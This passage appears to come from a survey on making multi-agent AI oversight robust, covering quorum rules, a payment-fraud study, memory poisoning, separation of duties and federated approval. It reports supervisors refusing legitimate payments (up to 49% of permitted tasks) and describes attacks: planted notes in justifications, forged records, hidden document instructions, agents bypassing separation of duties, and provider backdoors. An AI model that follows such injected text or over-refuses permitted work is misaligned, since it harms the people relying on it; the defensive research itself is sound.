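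Keeping e separate from f reduces the number of supervisors needed. With one liar and two fooled supervisors, seven supervisors are enough because a fooled supervisor signs only one of two conflicting actions. Treating the fooled supervisors as liars would bring the count to three liars and require ten supervisors. If all the supervisors are certain to see the same payment, the condition on conflicting actions is unnecessary, and six supervisors with a threshold of four would be enough.

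The two kinds of failure can also combine. *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* describes a case with two Byzantine agents and eight honest ones, who split five to three. The three honest agents in the minority and the two Byzantine agents made up the quorum of five, so the minority's verdict received a valid certificate. If the majority was right, then f = 2 and e = 3, and the quorum should have been at least six.

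### Estimating the budgets

He and Yu offer a theory and a way to calibrate it, but do not measure the budgets of any real group. To calibrate a group, a company gives it tasks with known answers. For each bad action, the company counts the honest supervisors that approve, and for each good one, it counts those whose support is unusable. It then sets e and u from the upper end of the statistical uncertainty, not from the average, and looks for a threshold that meets all three conditions.

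Their worked example uses invented figures for 1,000 tasks. Seven copies of one model have e = 5 and u = 2, so no threshold works, while seven supervisors from three model families have e = 2 and u = 1. The example illustrates the calculation but is not evidence that mixing three families would reduce e that much. Measurements by Kohli and by Gorbett and colleagues suggest the benefit could be far smaller.

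The example also allows each statistical budget to fail 5% of the time, so one bad payment in twenty could fool more than two honest supervisors without contradicting the estimate. A company that pays large invoices would want a much smaller allowance, which is harder to calibrate.

If a company tests n bad payments and none fools more than e supervisors, it can be 95% confident that the true share of bad payments that would do so is below about 3/n. With 500 tests, that is 0.6%. To support a claim of one in a million, it would need about three million bad payments. The company in the earlier example pays ten invoices an hour, and one in a thousand is a fraud, so it would need about 34,000 years to see that many, even working around the clock. He and Yu acknowledge that a few hundred examples cannot support such a claim.

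Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, showed that assuming programs fail independently does not avoid the long testing needed to establish a system's reliability. They considered three programs that vote once a second, each with a one-in-a-million chance of failing on each vote. If the failures are independent, the chance that the system fails within an hour is about one in 100 million. If not, it could be as high as one in 100. To tell which figure is closer, engineers would have to measure how often two programs fail together, and those joint failures must be at least as rare as failures of the whole system. Confirming independence would therefore take as long as testing the whole system.

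Artificial test cases are quicker to obtain than real frauds, but they may not resemble them. Chen found that even a question's format can affect whether every model gets it wrong. At least one model correctly answered each of 79 multiple-choice science questions. When he removed the answer choices and asked the models again, they all got the same ten questions wrong. A group of supervisors that does well on a multiple-choice test of fraud detection might do much worse with real invoices and emails.

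Fraudsters can also choose their cases, so an estimate from routine invoices is of little use for predicting how the models will handle an invoice written to mislead those particular models. For this reason, He and Yu recommend including forged evidence and ambiguous policies in the tests. They also suggest that a calibration expire, typically after 30 days, and that the company repeat it whenever a model, a tool or a source of evidence changes. Repeating it after every change can be hard, because a provider may update a model without announcing it.

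Gorbett and colleagues describe a way to find some shared errors without knowing the correct answers. A tester gives two models a claim and its opposite, for example that one number is smaller than another and that it is larger. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, so if both models accept both claims, they share an error. The test exposed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in the models' yes-or-no answers. It would miss the forged confirmation, though, because the supervisors would consistently say that the supplier had confirmed the account.

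Past errors alone are therefore a poor basis for choosing e. A company also has to work out which of its supervisors could be misled by the same forged document, faulty tool or model update, and set e to at least the size of the largest such group.

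## Approval rules based on what can fail together

If a company knows which supervisors can be misled by the same cause, it can often use a better rule than counting approvals. Suppose six supervisors check a payment. Two read the invoice, two read the supplier file and two read the supplier's website. One forged document can fool both supervisors that read it. If the company only counts approvals, it has to require three, because any two supervisors might be wrong. Two approvals are enough if they must come from supervisors that read different documents.

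### Fail-prone systems and the kernel rule

A fail-prone system is a list of sets of supervisors, where each set is one whose members may all fail at once. Malkhi and Reiter introduced it in their work on quorums, and *Asymmetric Distributed Trust* (2019) credits Hirt and Maurer with reaching the same idea independently. In the example, the list has three sets, one for the readers of each document.

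A kernel is a group of supervisors that does not fit inside any listed set. If the list is right, at least one member of a kernel is working correctly. The kernel rule releases a payment once the supervisors who have approved it form a kernel. The rule is safe when the check has one right answer, because everyone who approves a fraud then belongs to a single listed set. It is also live as long as no two listed sets together include every supervisor, because the supervisors that remain after any one listed set fails still form a kernel.

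Simple thresholds are the special case in which the list contains every group of f supervisors. The condition that no two listed sets together include everyone then gives the familiar minimum of 2f + 1 supervisors. The cases that need 3f + 1 correspond to the stronger condition that no three listed sets together include everyone.

### Three model families and three sources

Zanolini uses a grid to show what a list can do that a count can't. The grid has nine supervisors, one for each combination of three model families and three sources of evidence. The attacker can fool every supervisor in one family with text that works on that model, and can also forge one source to fool every supervisor that reads it. The table shows an attack on family B and the invoice.

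| | Invoice | Supplier file | Website |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family A | Fooled | Correct | Correct |
| Family B | Fooled | Fooled | Fooled |
| Family C | Fooled | Correct | Correct |

The attack fools 3 + 3 − 1 = 5 supervisors, since one of them belongs to both groups. Five is a majority of nine, so a majority vote would approve a fraudulent payment. Requiring six approvals would stop it, but the same attack could then block a correct payment, because only four supervisors would still approve. No threshold prevents both failures, because it would have to be at least six to stop the fraud and at most four to let the correct payment through.

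The kernel rule gets both cases right. Its list has nine sets, one for each combination of a family and a source. The five supervisors that approve the fraud form one of these sets, so their approval is not enough. When the attacker tries to block a correct payment instead, the four remaining approvers come from two families and two sources. No set on the list contains more than three of them, so they form a kernel and the payment goes through.

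Giving some supervisors more weight does not make voting work, whatever the weights are. Let the weights add up to 1. Safety requires a threshold higher than the total weight of the five fooled supervisors, and liveness requires the other four to reach that threshold. The four must therefore outweigh the five, so every possible attack must fool less than half of the total weight. But each supervisor belongs to five of the nine attack sets, so the nine attacks fool an average of 5/9 of the weight, and at least one must fool that much or more.

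Voting fails here because the grid is small. In a larger grid, with four families and four sources, an attack would fool seven of the 16 supervisors. Requiring eight approvals would then stop the fooled supervisors from approving an action on their own, while the other nine could still approve one without them.

### Counting causes instead of supervisors

*The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) proposes finding the smallest number of shared causes that together affect enough supervisors to approve an action. If three approvals out of five are enough, and three supervisors read the same out-of-date cache, that number is one. Adding a sixth supervisor without raising the threshold can't increase this number, because the original three can still approve the action by themselves.

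He and Yu tested the idea in a simulation with three supervisors and a two-approval rule. When a fault corrupted evidence that all three shared, the group approved 97.3% of unsafe actions if the supervisors all ran the same model and 96.8% if they ran three different models. When they ran the same model but each had separate evidence, the group approved 6.7% of unsafe actions. These results follow largely from how He and Yu programmed the simulation, which in this comparison left out faults shared by a whole model family. They also prepared 120 tasks for testing real models but report no results from them.

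Counting causes also fails on the three-by-three grid. One family and one source are enough to fool five supervisors, so a safe rule based on the count must refuse any group of approvers that two causes could account for. But the four correct supervisors left after such an attack come from only two families, so the rule would refuse them too. The kernel rule rejects the five fooled supervisors and accepts the four correct ones because its list includes one family with one source but not two families.

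### Testing the theory on payments

Zanolini's study, published in October 2026, tested whether real models fail in the pattern this grid shows. An agent proposed a payment and attached a free-text justification. The correct account and amount appeared in three records: the invoice email, the vendor record in the company's accounting system and the supplier's web portal. Each supervisor was a language model that saw the request, the payment, the justification and one of these records. The study combined each of four small open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 3 8B, Qwen 3.5 9B and Gemma 4 E4B) with each of the three records, which made twelve supervisors. The payments and suppliers were fictional.

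The attacker could alter a record, add a misleading note to one, or put a note in the justification, and some attacks combined these methods. The goal was to get either a fraud approved or a correct payment refused. Zanolini repeated each attack on 20 payments. For each attack, the supervisors that were wrong on at least half of the payments formed one set on the list.

Zanolini pre-registered the study, writing down the hypotheses and the criteria for judging them before querying any model. Zanolini made one change after a trial run on payments without attacks, in which Llama approved some obvious frauds. The new instructions had the models compare each payment with the record field by field. Zanolini says this plausibly helped produce the clean pattern of failures described below.

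The pilot's 30,888 verdicts contradicted the main hypothesis. Two of the listed sets together included all twelve supervisors, so according to the theory no rule could be both safe and live. The plan was to cancel the larger study in that case, and Zanolini did. The pilot also did not support a second hypothesis, that the kernel rule for the grid would let fewer frauds through than the best counting rule. The two rules differed by 0.2 percentage points, and the confidence interval included zero.

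Supervisors tended to be wrong together when they read the same source. Sharing a model family barely predicted shared errors, contrary to the assumption behind the grid.

### Why wrongful approval and wrongful refusal need separate lists

An attacker had talked both of the sets that included everyone into refusing correct payments, but neither had approved a fraud. The pilot had put both kinds of error on one list, so it treated every supervisor that might refuse wrongly as one that might also approve wrongly.

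Zanolini separated wrongful approvals from wrongful refusals and found that different sets of supervisors could fail together in each case. Each set for wrongful approval consisted of the four supervisors that read one source, because an altered record fooled only the supervisors that read it, and notes in the justification hardly ever got a fraud approved (one of 4,320 verdicts). The sets for wrongful refusal had eight to ten supervisors and spanned all three sources, because every supervisor read the justification and several models followed notes placed there.

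With two lists, a safe and live rule exists if every pairing of a set from the approval list with a set from the refusal list leaves out at least one supervisor. Zanolini calls this the cross-cover condition. Two small groups of supervisors show why it matters. Each includes at least one rule engine, ordinary code that compares the payment with a record. A persuasive note can't change a rule engine's decision, but an altered record can.

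| Group | Invoice | Accounting record | Portal | Approvers left if a note persuades every model to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Language model | Rule engine | Rule engine | Both rule engines |
| Second | Language model | Rule engine | Language model | One rule engine |

In the first group, requiring two approvals works. One altered record can produce only one false approval, and one note can remove only one approval from a correct payment.

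No approval rule works for the second group. Suppose that on Monday a note persuades both models to refuse a correct payment, so only the rule engine approves it. On Tuesday someone alters the accounting record, and the rule engine approves a fraudulent payment that both models refuse. The gateway receives the same verdicts on both days, but it should pay on Monday and refuse on Tuesday. Weighing the refusals or waiting longer would not help, because the gateway would still have the same information on both days.

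The condition also has a version for plain counts. If b supervisors may be compromised, a more may approve wrongly and r more may refuse wrongly, the group needs

n ≥ a + r + 2b + 1

members. The budgets that He and Yu set for the Honest Quorum Problem lead to the same minimum, with f in place of b, e in place of a and u in place of r.

A company can write its rule from the approval list alone, because the kernel rule built from that list approves every payment that any safe rule could approve. The approval list is also usually easier to work out. In Zanolini's study, it followed directly from who read what, whereas the refusal list depended on which notes the attacker had thought of so far. The study's rule was to pay if the approvers had read at least two sources.

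### Two sources against the best count

Zanolini came up with the two-list explanation after seeing the pilot's results, so it needed a test on new data. A second pre-registered study used new payments and attacks and collected 111,752 verdicts. It also gave the attacker better feedback, since the pilot's attacker had received almost none when trying to get frauds approved. Even so, no note in the justification got its target model to approve more than 8.3% of the frauds used to develop that note. For wrongful approval, the sets that could fail together were again the readers of each source.

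Zanolini tuned each rule on half of the attacks and tested it on the other half.

| Rule | Frauds paid | Correct payments blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Approvers have read at least two sources | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| Vote weighted by each supervisor's past accuracy | 0.1% | 7.4% |
| Kernel rule for one family and one source | 0.0% | 20.6% |
| Five approvals out of twelve | 0.1% | 33.2% |
| Seven approvals out of twelve | 0.0% | 57.1% |
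| All twelve approvals | 0.0% | 99.3% |

The two-source rule blocked 6.5 percentage points fewer correct payments than the weighted vote, which was the best of the counting rules (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 9.8 points). Almost all the correct payments in the test were under attack, so a company should see far fewer refusals in ordinary use.

Simple counts did badly because four supervisors read each source, so a count must require at least five approvals to withstand one altered record. If a note then persuades eight supervisors to refuse, the remaining four are too few to approve the payment, even if they have read different records. Under the two-source rule, two approvals can be enough if they come from readers of different sources.

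The kernel rule for the original grid was safe, but it blocked many payments because it also guarded against whole model families being fooled into approving a fraud, which never happened. Listing failures that don't occur makes the rule stricter than necessary.

The two-source rule's advantage was smaller in some further checks. When Zanolini tuned the rules without the attacks aimed at one model family and then tested them on those attacks, the two-source rule led by 3.6 to 5.3 points. In three of the four cases, the lead was below the five-point margin set in advance as practically important.

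The two-source rule can still approve a fraudulent payment if one record is altered and a supervisor reading another record makes an unrelated mistake. A stricter version required at least two approvals to remain after excluding those from the readers of any one source. It approved no fraudulent payments, but it blocked 13.2% of correct ones. Zanolini had predicted that the stricter rule would increase the share of correct payments blocked by at most two percentage points.

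Zanolini also considered an attacker who knows the rule and picks the most damaging of the tested attacks. This attacker could block 10% of correct payments under the two-source rule, 60% under the weighted vote and 100% under a majority. In a separate test, a small model acting as the attacker wrote new notes against each of the first two rules and changed no decisions on 40 test payments per goal. It rewrote only one text field, so a stronger attacker might do better.

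### The worst-case test and the rule engine

The second study also tested the cross-cover condition on every attack, and the condition did not hold. One note in the justification led ten of the twelve supervisors to refuse correct payments. The other two, a Qwen and a Gemma supervisor, both read the invoice, and an altered invoice could make them both approve a fraud. No rule based on these twelve supervisors can therefore handle both attacks.

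The condition failed only narrowly. Some of the ten refused only 50% to 65% of the payments, and the condition held in 75% of random resamples of the data. The narrow margin is probably why the two-source rule still blocked so few payments on average. But under the plan, a failure here would make the study's worst-case result negative, and Zanolini reports it that way.

The plan also included a second group with a thirteenth supervisor, a rule engine that checked the accounting record. Under the same note, the approvers were the two invoice readers and the rule engine, and together they had read two sources. The cross-cover condition now held for every measured attack and in every resample. The two-source rule blocked 0.6% of correct payments, compared with 5.8% for the best counting rule. Adding the rule engine also made it possible for some weighted vote to be safe and live on the measured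 attacks, though counting was still less effective in practice.

One rule engine is not enough against an attacker who alters a record and persuades every model to refuse the same payment. If the attacker can alter b records, the group needs 2b + 1 rule engines on independent records, so it needs three when b = 1. Zanolini concedes that three rule engines could handle this particular task without language models if all three records were structured tables. Models are useful because some records, such as invoice emails and web pages, are not tables, and because some checks, such as whether a payment duplicates an earlier one, can take judgement.

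Hiding the justification is a simpler defence. When Zanolini hid it from the supervisors, no attack fooled any of them on as many as half of the payments, and no note blocked more than 6.7% of payments for any model family. Anthropic's auto mode similarly removes the agent's prose before the classifier sees the action.

### Frontier models

Zanolini later replayed 340 cases from the pilot on larger models. These tests were not pre-registered. Each model acted as three supervisors, one per source.

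Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro were wrong only when the attacker had altered the record they were reading. The same was true of Gemini 4 Argon, except that a planted note made it refuse one correct payment. The open model DeepSeek-V3.2 was much easier to manipulate. Notes in the justification made it refuse 45% of the correct payments they targeted, a rate about as bad as that of the small models. Such notes misled Gemma, the smallest model in the study, less often than DeepSeek, so a model's size is a poor guide to how easily it can be persuaded.

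The benefit of the two-source rule depends on the mix of supervisors. With Opus and Astra, neither the rule nor an ordinary majority vote made any errors on the test attacks. With three DeepSeek supervisors, both rules blocked 34.5% of correct payments, because the same model read the same justification three times. Counting sources is most useful when an attacker can persuade some supervisors but not all.

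The replayed notes were a weak test of the large models because they had been written for the small ones. Zanolini therefore had other models write notes specifically for Opus. With DeepSeek as the writer, none of 640 verdicts changed. With a small Llama model as the writer, no frauds got through, but Opus refused 11 of 320 correct payments, all in one group of tests. In that group, the Llama model had refused to help, and its refusal ended up in the invoice email. The refusal contained no instructions for Opus, but Opus treated it as a sign that someone had tampered with the evidence.

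A follow-up test confirmed this. Opus refused 30% of correct payments when the invoice contained that line and none when it contained a neutral line instead. Astra, Argon and DeepSeek refused none with either line. Such caution is reasonable in a single supervisor, but it gives an attacker another way to block payments. It affects only the supervisors that read the suspicious-looking source. If two of the three sources looked suspicious, and each of their readers independently refused 30% of the time, 91% of correct payments (1 − 0.3²) would still go through under the two-source rule, compared with 49% (0.7²) under a rule requiring all three approvals.

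The attacks on Opus cost only about $76, and the zeros apply only to the notes these writers produced. If someone found a note that persuaded models to approve frauds, the sets of models that can wrongly approve together would include models from different sources, and the two-source rule would no longer be safe.

All the evidence also comes from one kind of task, in which the supervisors can look up the right answer for every payment. Zanolini expects the results to carry over to similar checks, such as refunds or changes of bank details, but did not test those checks. Judgements such as whether an email is appropriate need the stronger condition on three sets, which the study did not measure. The supervisors would also approve a payment that nobody should have requested if it matched every record.

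### Trusted sources that share a domain

The two-source rule assumes that one attacker cannot easily control both sources. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) tested what happens when apparently separate sources are not independent. It studied agents that keep notes between sessions. Such an agent might copy a false account number from a web page into its notes without recording the source, then act on it weeks later.

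Louck's design records the origin of each note when the agent writes it. The supervisor allows a payment that depends on information from an untrusted origin only if two independent trusted sources confirm the information or the user authorises that specific payment. Two sources count as independent if they have separate cryptographic identities, separate administrators and no shared upstream data. Sources that fail this test belong to the same domain and count as one source.

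The table shows how often attacks succeeded across three models when the attacker controlled some of the trusted sources.

| Sources the attacker controls | Confirmations required | Counting sources | Counting domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 2 | 0% | 0% |
| Two in the same domain | 2 | 67% | 0% |
| Two in separate domains | 2 | 67% | 67% |
| Two in separate domains | 3 | 0% | 0% |

The most important result is in the second row, where counting domains stopped an attack that a plain count allowed, without requiring more confirmations. This follows from the design, which counts two sources in one domain as a single confirmation, so the experiment mainly shows that the software works as intended. The figure reaches only 67%, presumably because the models did not always attempt the harmful action, even when the supervisor would have allowed it.

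The protection depends on the supervisor knowing which sources share a domain. If the supervisor doesn't know that two databases copy the same upstream file, it will count them as two confirmations, and one false entry in that file will be enough for approval.

### How often independent sources exist

Zanolini's task had three independent records by design, but real facts often have fewer. In *Certified Multi-Source Integrity for Structured Agent Actions*, Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) measured how many separate parties an attacker would have to corrupt to remove all the evidence for a fact. If a country's sanctions list copies an entry from the United Nations list, the two lists count as one, because corrupting the UN entry removes both.

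Among 70,966 people and organisations under sanctions, about 75% appeared to rest on a single authority and only about 15% on three or more. Even these figures probably overstate how independent the authorities are, because they may share information in ways the data does not show.

Pandey and colleagues found a clearer example of false independence when they looked for evidence of where the code in 450 software packages came from. None of the packages had three independent sources of evidence. For 16% of them, there were three sources that seemed independent: the package registry, a signed record of how the package was built, and a statement in the code repository. But the last two both depended on GitHub, so an attacker who took over the repository could forge both.

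If an attacker can corrupt k of N independent sources, requiring all of them to agree is safe when N > k, but a single false source can block the action. Getting the right answer despite the attack requires N > 2k. To withstand one corrupted source, a company therefore needs two sources to avoid paying a fraudulent invoice, and three to also keep paying correct ones.

Pandey and colleagues also tested such a rule on payments with five documents, one of which contained a planted instruction. Four of the five models they tried followed the instruction. When these models read all the documents together and acted on their own conclusions, they made the fraudulent payment in 72% to 100% of attacks. When each model read the documents separately and fixed code compared the answers, no fraudulent payment went through. The same model still read every document, so a fault in how it reads invoices could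 affect all five answers.

No voting rule is safe when there is only one source and the attacker may have corrupted it. The true value could be anything, and adding supervisors that read the same document does not change this. Pandey and colleagues treat a supplier's account number as a fact with only one source. Their system pays only if the account is on a list that the company made when it first took on the supplier and the bank confirms that the name matches the account. The €40,000 transfer is then safe only if the attacker cannot tamper with either check.

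## Dividing supervision between roles and organisations

The company's list of known accounts and the bank's name check serve different purposes, and different organisations run them. A company can divide supervision by role in this way, so that each supervisor checks one aspect of an action. Organisations can also divide supervision among themselves, so that none of them controls the whole system.

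### AgentBound's three authorities

*Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) describes AgentBound, a design that checks each proposed action against three sets of rules, called authorities. The table shows how they apply to the €40,000 transfer.

| Authority | Who sets it and what it covers | Verdict on the transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Delegated authorisation | The agent's owner sets what the agent may access and how much it may spend | Permit, because the amount is within the limit |
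| Behavioural constitution | The owner signs rules on when the agent may act and when it must ask | Review, because nobody has confirmed the new account |
| Site action contract | The bank declares how risky, visible and reversible each action is | Permit, with a note that the transfer is irreversible |

The possible verdicts are permit, review and deny, and the strictest one applies. The transfer therefore goes to review, and the agent can pay only after a person has confirmed the account. The lowest spending limit also applies, so if the authorisation allows €50,000 and the constitution €45,000, the agent may spend €45,000. A person who approves the payment during review satisfies the constitution but can't raise the spending limit. No authority can override another's denial.

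A corrupt authority can therefore block any action or withdraw its own objection, but it can't overrule another authority's denial. Only the constitution contains the rule about changed accounts, so an intruder who stole the owner's signing key and removed that rule could get the false payment through even if the other two authorities worked properly. Suppose an intruder has a 1% chance of corrupting each authority, independently of the others. If all three enforced the rule, the chance of a false payment would be one in a million, but because only one does, it is 1%. The chance that the intruder can block payments is about 3%, because any one of the three authorities can block them.

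All three authorities also depend on one central service, which fetches the rules, works out the verdicts and combines them. Kaul and colleagues place this service in the trusted computing base. For each decision, the agent and the service sign a receipt that records the exact version of every rule. An auditor can rerun the decision from the receipt and detect whether the service combined the verdicts wrongly, though by then the money may be gone. If the recorded facts were false, the rerun will give the same wrong answer. Kaul and colleagues have designed a benchmark for AgentBound but have not reported results.

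### An executor that checks permission again

*Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (Safin, Zisad and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the last component in a chain itself checks whether an action is permitted. In the pipeline, a researcher agent gathers information, a validator agent reviews the proposed action, and an executor made of ordinary code carries it out. The agents were given 60 tasks, 24 of them forbidden, on a database of 1,000 email records.

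To simulate a compromised validator, the team replaced it with code that forged approvals and had the key to sign them. Every forbidden action went through when the executor trusted the validator, but none did when the executor required a signed approval and also looked up the action in the policy. The validator was compromised in every trial.

A further run tested the two checks separately. The signature check alone stopped nothing because the attacker held the key, while the policy lookup alone stopped every forbidden action. A valid signature shows where an approval came from, but not whether the policy permits the action.

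The perfect score is partly due to the design of the test, because the policy in the main experiment copied the labels that the team used to grade the results. The team repeated the attack with a separate, hand-written list of allowed actions and again blocked everything, but the same people had written the tasks, and the list matched the labels on all 60 tasks. The experiment shows that an executor can enforce a correct policy despite a hostile validator, but not how hard it is to write such a policy for real work.

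A compromised validator can still refuse every legitimate task, because the executor acts only on approved ones. It can also approve actions that the policy permits but a careful reviewer would stop. An intruder could now do the most damage by taking control of the executor or its policy file, since either could let any action through.

An honest validator can also block a lot of legitimate work. In another test, a document contained a false claim that someone had already approved the task. The validator never approved a forbidden action, but it refused 49% of the permitted ones, apparently because the claim looked suspicious. Safin and colleagues added a model that removed such claims before the validator saw them, which cut wrongful refusals to 7%. The validator then approved 4% of the forbidden actions, but the executor blocked all of those.

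### Keeping the roles separate

Dividing roles helps only if the agent can't fill several of them. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) cites an industry warning that agents can defeat a separation of duties by routing approvals through one another.

Jing's own design has four roles. A planner drafts an action, a gate with fixed rules accepts or refuses it, an executor runs it, and an auditor reviews the log. The planner can't alter the gate, the rules or the log. Each approval covers the exact contents of the file that will run, and the executor accepts that approval only once.

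Jing tested 117 disguised versions of forbidden commands. Without supervision, 98.3% got through. The four roles reduced this to 30.8%, and a model of an operating-system sandbox predicted that adding the sandbox would reduce it to 7.7%. When Jing ran 66 attacks against the real sandbox, 5 (7.6%) succeeded, but they were not the ones the model had predicted.

The full system also refused 11.1% of legitimate tasks, even though the gate had approved all of them. The gate and the sandbox had different lists of places where the agent could write, so the sandbox rejected some work that the gate had allowed. Companies that divide supervision by role should expect such mismatches and test for them.

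When two programs wrote to the auditor's log at the same time, about 10% of the records disappeared, and with eight programs 31% did. A file lock stopped the losses but made each write about 4.5 times slower. Jing did not test colluding agents, so the experiment doesn't show whether the design would withstand agents that approve each other's requests.

### Certificate authorities without a common root

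When agents from different companies deal with each other, each company needs a way to check the identity of the other's agent. Internet security usually relies on a hierarchy, in which a root authority vouches for other authorities and they vouch for everyone else. An intruder who controls the root can impersonate anyone below it.

Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, remove the root. Each organisation runs its own certificate authority, which can vouch only for that organisation's agents. Suppose the payment agent wants to ask the supplier's agent about the changed bank details:

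1. The two companies have already exchanged their authorities' public keys.
2. The payment agent signs its request and attaches a certificate from its own company's authority.
3. The supplier's supervisor, which ATI calls a reference monitor, checks the signature and the certificate's expiry date. It also checks that the authority is vouching for its own company and that the supplier has not revoked that company.
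4. The supervisor can compare the model, tools and system prompt that the payment agent reports with a list its company has approved.
5. The supervisor checks each database operation. Agents from other organisations may read some records but never change them.

Nguyen and Husain simulated eight organisations and tested attacks on two of them, using five older language models. A panel of models judged whether each attack had succeeded.

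| Attack | Stopped with no defence | Stopped with all the checks |
|---|---|---|
| An authority vouches for another organisation's agent | 75% | 100% |
| Someone replaces the agent's model | 0% | 100% |
| One organisation tells another to change its own records | 15% | 71% |
| A document contains hidden instructions | 51% | 52% |
| An agent combines private data from two offices | 31% | 32% |
| All 14 attacks | 43% | 84% |

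Without the checks, any protection came from models that happened to refuse. The checks made the largest difference where code could recognise the violation, and almost none where the attack looked like normal work. They took about 174 microseconds per request, because the supplier's supervisor decides alone, without a vote.

A corrupt authority can issue false certificates for its own organisation's agents but not for anyone else's. As with partitioning agents between supervisors, it becomes more likely that some authority will be compromised, but each compromise exposes the identities of only one organisation's agents. A compromised computer can also falsely report that it is running the approved model. Nguyen and Husain suggest that security hardware could make such reports more trustworthy, but their prototype does not use it.

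### Federated governance and joint approval

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, August 2026), which the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, distinguishes three settings. In the simplest, one organisation governs every agent. Under "federated governance", several organisations each govern their own agents and follow common rules. In open environments, agents meet with no shared rules.

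The common rules have two layers. An agreement sets out what each organisation must do, how the organisations resolve disputes and who is liable. Shared infrastructure provides message formats, identity checks and monitoring. The participants can write the rules together, or one party, such as an online marketplace, can write them for everyone. A marketplace that writes the rules may be a central supervisor even if hundreds of companies take part.

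Federated governance in this sense still leaves each action to a single supervisor, rather than requiring several to approve it. In the invoice example, the supplier's supervisor decides what the payment agent may read, and the company's supervisor decides whether to pay. If an intruder controls the company's supervisor, the supplier's supervisor can't stop the payment.

With joint approval, no supervisor can approve a payment alone. The bank could require signatures from any two of three supervisors, run separately by the company, its auditor and its insurer. If each has an independent 1% chance of compromise, the chance that an intruder can approve a false payment falls from 1% to about 0.03%. Zhu and colleagues confirmed the mechanism in a controlled test with three signing rules. False claims got through only when the attacker had enough signers to satisfy the rule, and then all of them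 did.

Supervisors that watch only their own agents can also miss what the agents do together. *Deny Without Disabling* (2026) points out that a check for a complete secret code can pass at each agent while the group assembles the code without permission to release it. In its example, one agent supplies the digits 12, another supplies 34, and a third joins them into the secret access code 1234. If the agents belonged to different companies, perhaps no company's supervisor would see both halves.

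Joint approval takes longer and requires more organisations to see the data, so it makes most sense for a few serious actions. Each organisation can supervise its own agents' routine work.

### What the organisations may still share

*AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) describes a system for agents with different owners and no central coordinator. Agents vote on the rules for their shared work, ordinary software carries out the work under those rules, and people settle disputes. The paper still lists eight things that have to be trusted. A federation of supervisors is likely to have a similar list.

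If the bank's interface checks the signatures itself, the payment doesn't depend on an honest gateway, but the bank has to support the federation's signing method. *ChainIT Transaction Truth* (2026) describes a related gap in digital wallets. A company may require two officers to approve a transfer, while a different group of technical signers holds shares of the wallet's key. If the wallet checks only the technical signatures, those signers can pay without the officers. Requiring both the officers' approval and the technical signatures closes this gap, but it lets either group hold up a payment.

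Suppose a payment needs three approvals and the federation has four supervisors. Anyone with an administrator key that can add members without raising the threshold could register three more supervisors and approve the payment alone. ATI has no common administrator because each organisation decides for itself whom to trust. However, every pair of organisations has to exchange keys, which means 28 exchanges for eight organisations and 4,950 for a hundred. If a key is stolen, every partner must also learn that it is no longer valid. Nguyen and Husain have not built a way to notify partners or measured how long recovery takes. Alternatively, existing members could vote on every change, as Enclawed's coordinators do when they evict another coordinator, but absent or hostile members could then delay urgent replacements.

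Organisations that run the same supervisor software share its flaws. For example, ATI's prototype stores a certificate's expiry date outside the part that the authority signs, so the signature doesn't protect the date. The flaw is easy to fix, but if every organisation ran this code, all of them would be exposed until they updated. They could write separate versions, which costs more and, as Knight and Leveson found, doesn't prevent shared mistakes. A cheaper remedy is to update one supervisor at a time, so that a malicious release like LiteLLM's doesn't reach them all at once, although this also delays security fixes for some of them.

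**The model provider.** AgentCity's sixth assumption is that no provider has trained its model to misbehave under hidden conditions. A provider that did so could compromise every agent and supervisor using the model, and checking one copy's work with another copy would be useless. Ruan and Zhang recommend using models from several providers. The federation then has to test and maintain several models, and some may be less accurate than the best one. Using several providers should help more against sabotage or an outage at one company than against ordinary mistakes, which models from different companies often share. An organisation may not know that it shares a provider with its partners. Reid and colleagues note that it can find out only if the common agreement requires everyone to disclose their models.

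A federation usually needs someone who can stop it in an emergency or reverse a bad decision. If one person can do this alone, the federation again has a single point of failure. AgentCity gives this power to a panel of at least five people, preferably seven. The same person can't be the sole approver of more than two consecutive decisions of one type, and anyone with a link to an agent in the dispute must stand aside. Panel members also put up money they can lose for misconduct.

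For a panel of seven, the formula in *AgentCity* puts the cost of bribing enough members at no less than five-sevenths (about 71%) of the value at stake. Ruan and Zhang conclude that bribery would be irrational, but an attacker who expected to gain the full value would still make a profit. Panels are also slow and expensive. Under the default settings, AgentCity takes in $51,000 a month and pays out $98,700, partly to reward the people who govern it. If attackers controlled both the panel and most of the agents, nothing else in the design would stop them. Ruan and Zhang have published a plan for testing AgentCity but no results.

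### Disagreements and vetoes

Organisations that approve actions together need a rule for when they disagree. *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing agents, distinguishes two such rules. "All-of" authority requires approval from everyone concerned, so a purchase might need approval from the requester, the manager and the finance department. "Any-of" authority requires only one approval, which suits emergencies, such as when a hospital lets any senior clinician authorise an exception. SARC uses all-of authority unless the designer explicitly chooses otherwise.

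If every party must approve a payment, any one of them can block a good payment, but if one approval is enough, a single mistake can release a bad one. A threshold such as two out of three is a compromise, but it allows the other two parties to outvote an organisation on how its own money is spent. A company could avoid this by keeping a veto over its own payments and also requiring approval from either of the other two.

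Some disagreements arise because organisations give the same word different meanings. Reid and colleagues give "deadline" and "authorised" as examples of fields that two companies might interpret differently. A supplier's system might mark a bank account as "confirmed" when someone has merely acknowledged an email, while the company's supervisor takes it to mean that someone has verified the account by phone. Both supervisors could then follow their own rules correctly and still let a fraudulent payment through. Shared definitions reduce this risk, but the organisations have to agree on them and keep them up to date.

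Information can also go out of date during a negotiation. In another of their examples, a company cuts its purchasing agent's limit from $20,000 to $10,000 while the agent is negotiating with a supplier. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. Within one company, an administrator might cancel the order. But here the supplier may already have shipped the goods, and the company can't reverse the deal alone.

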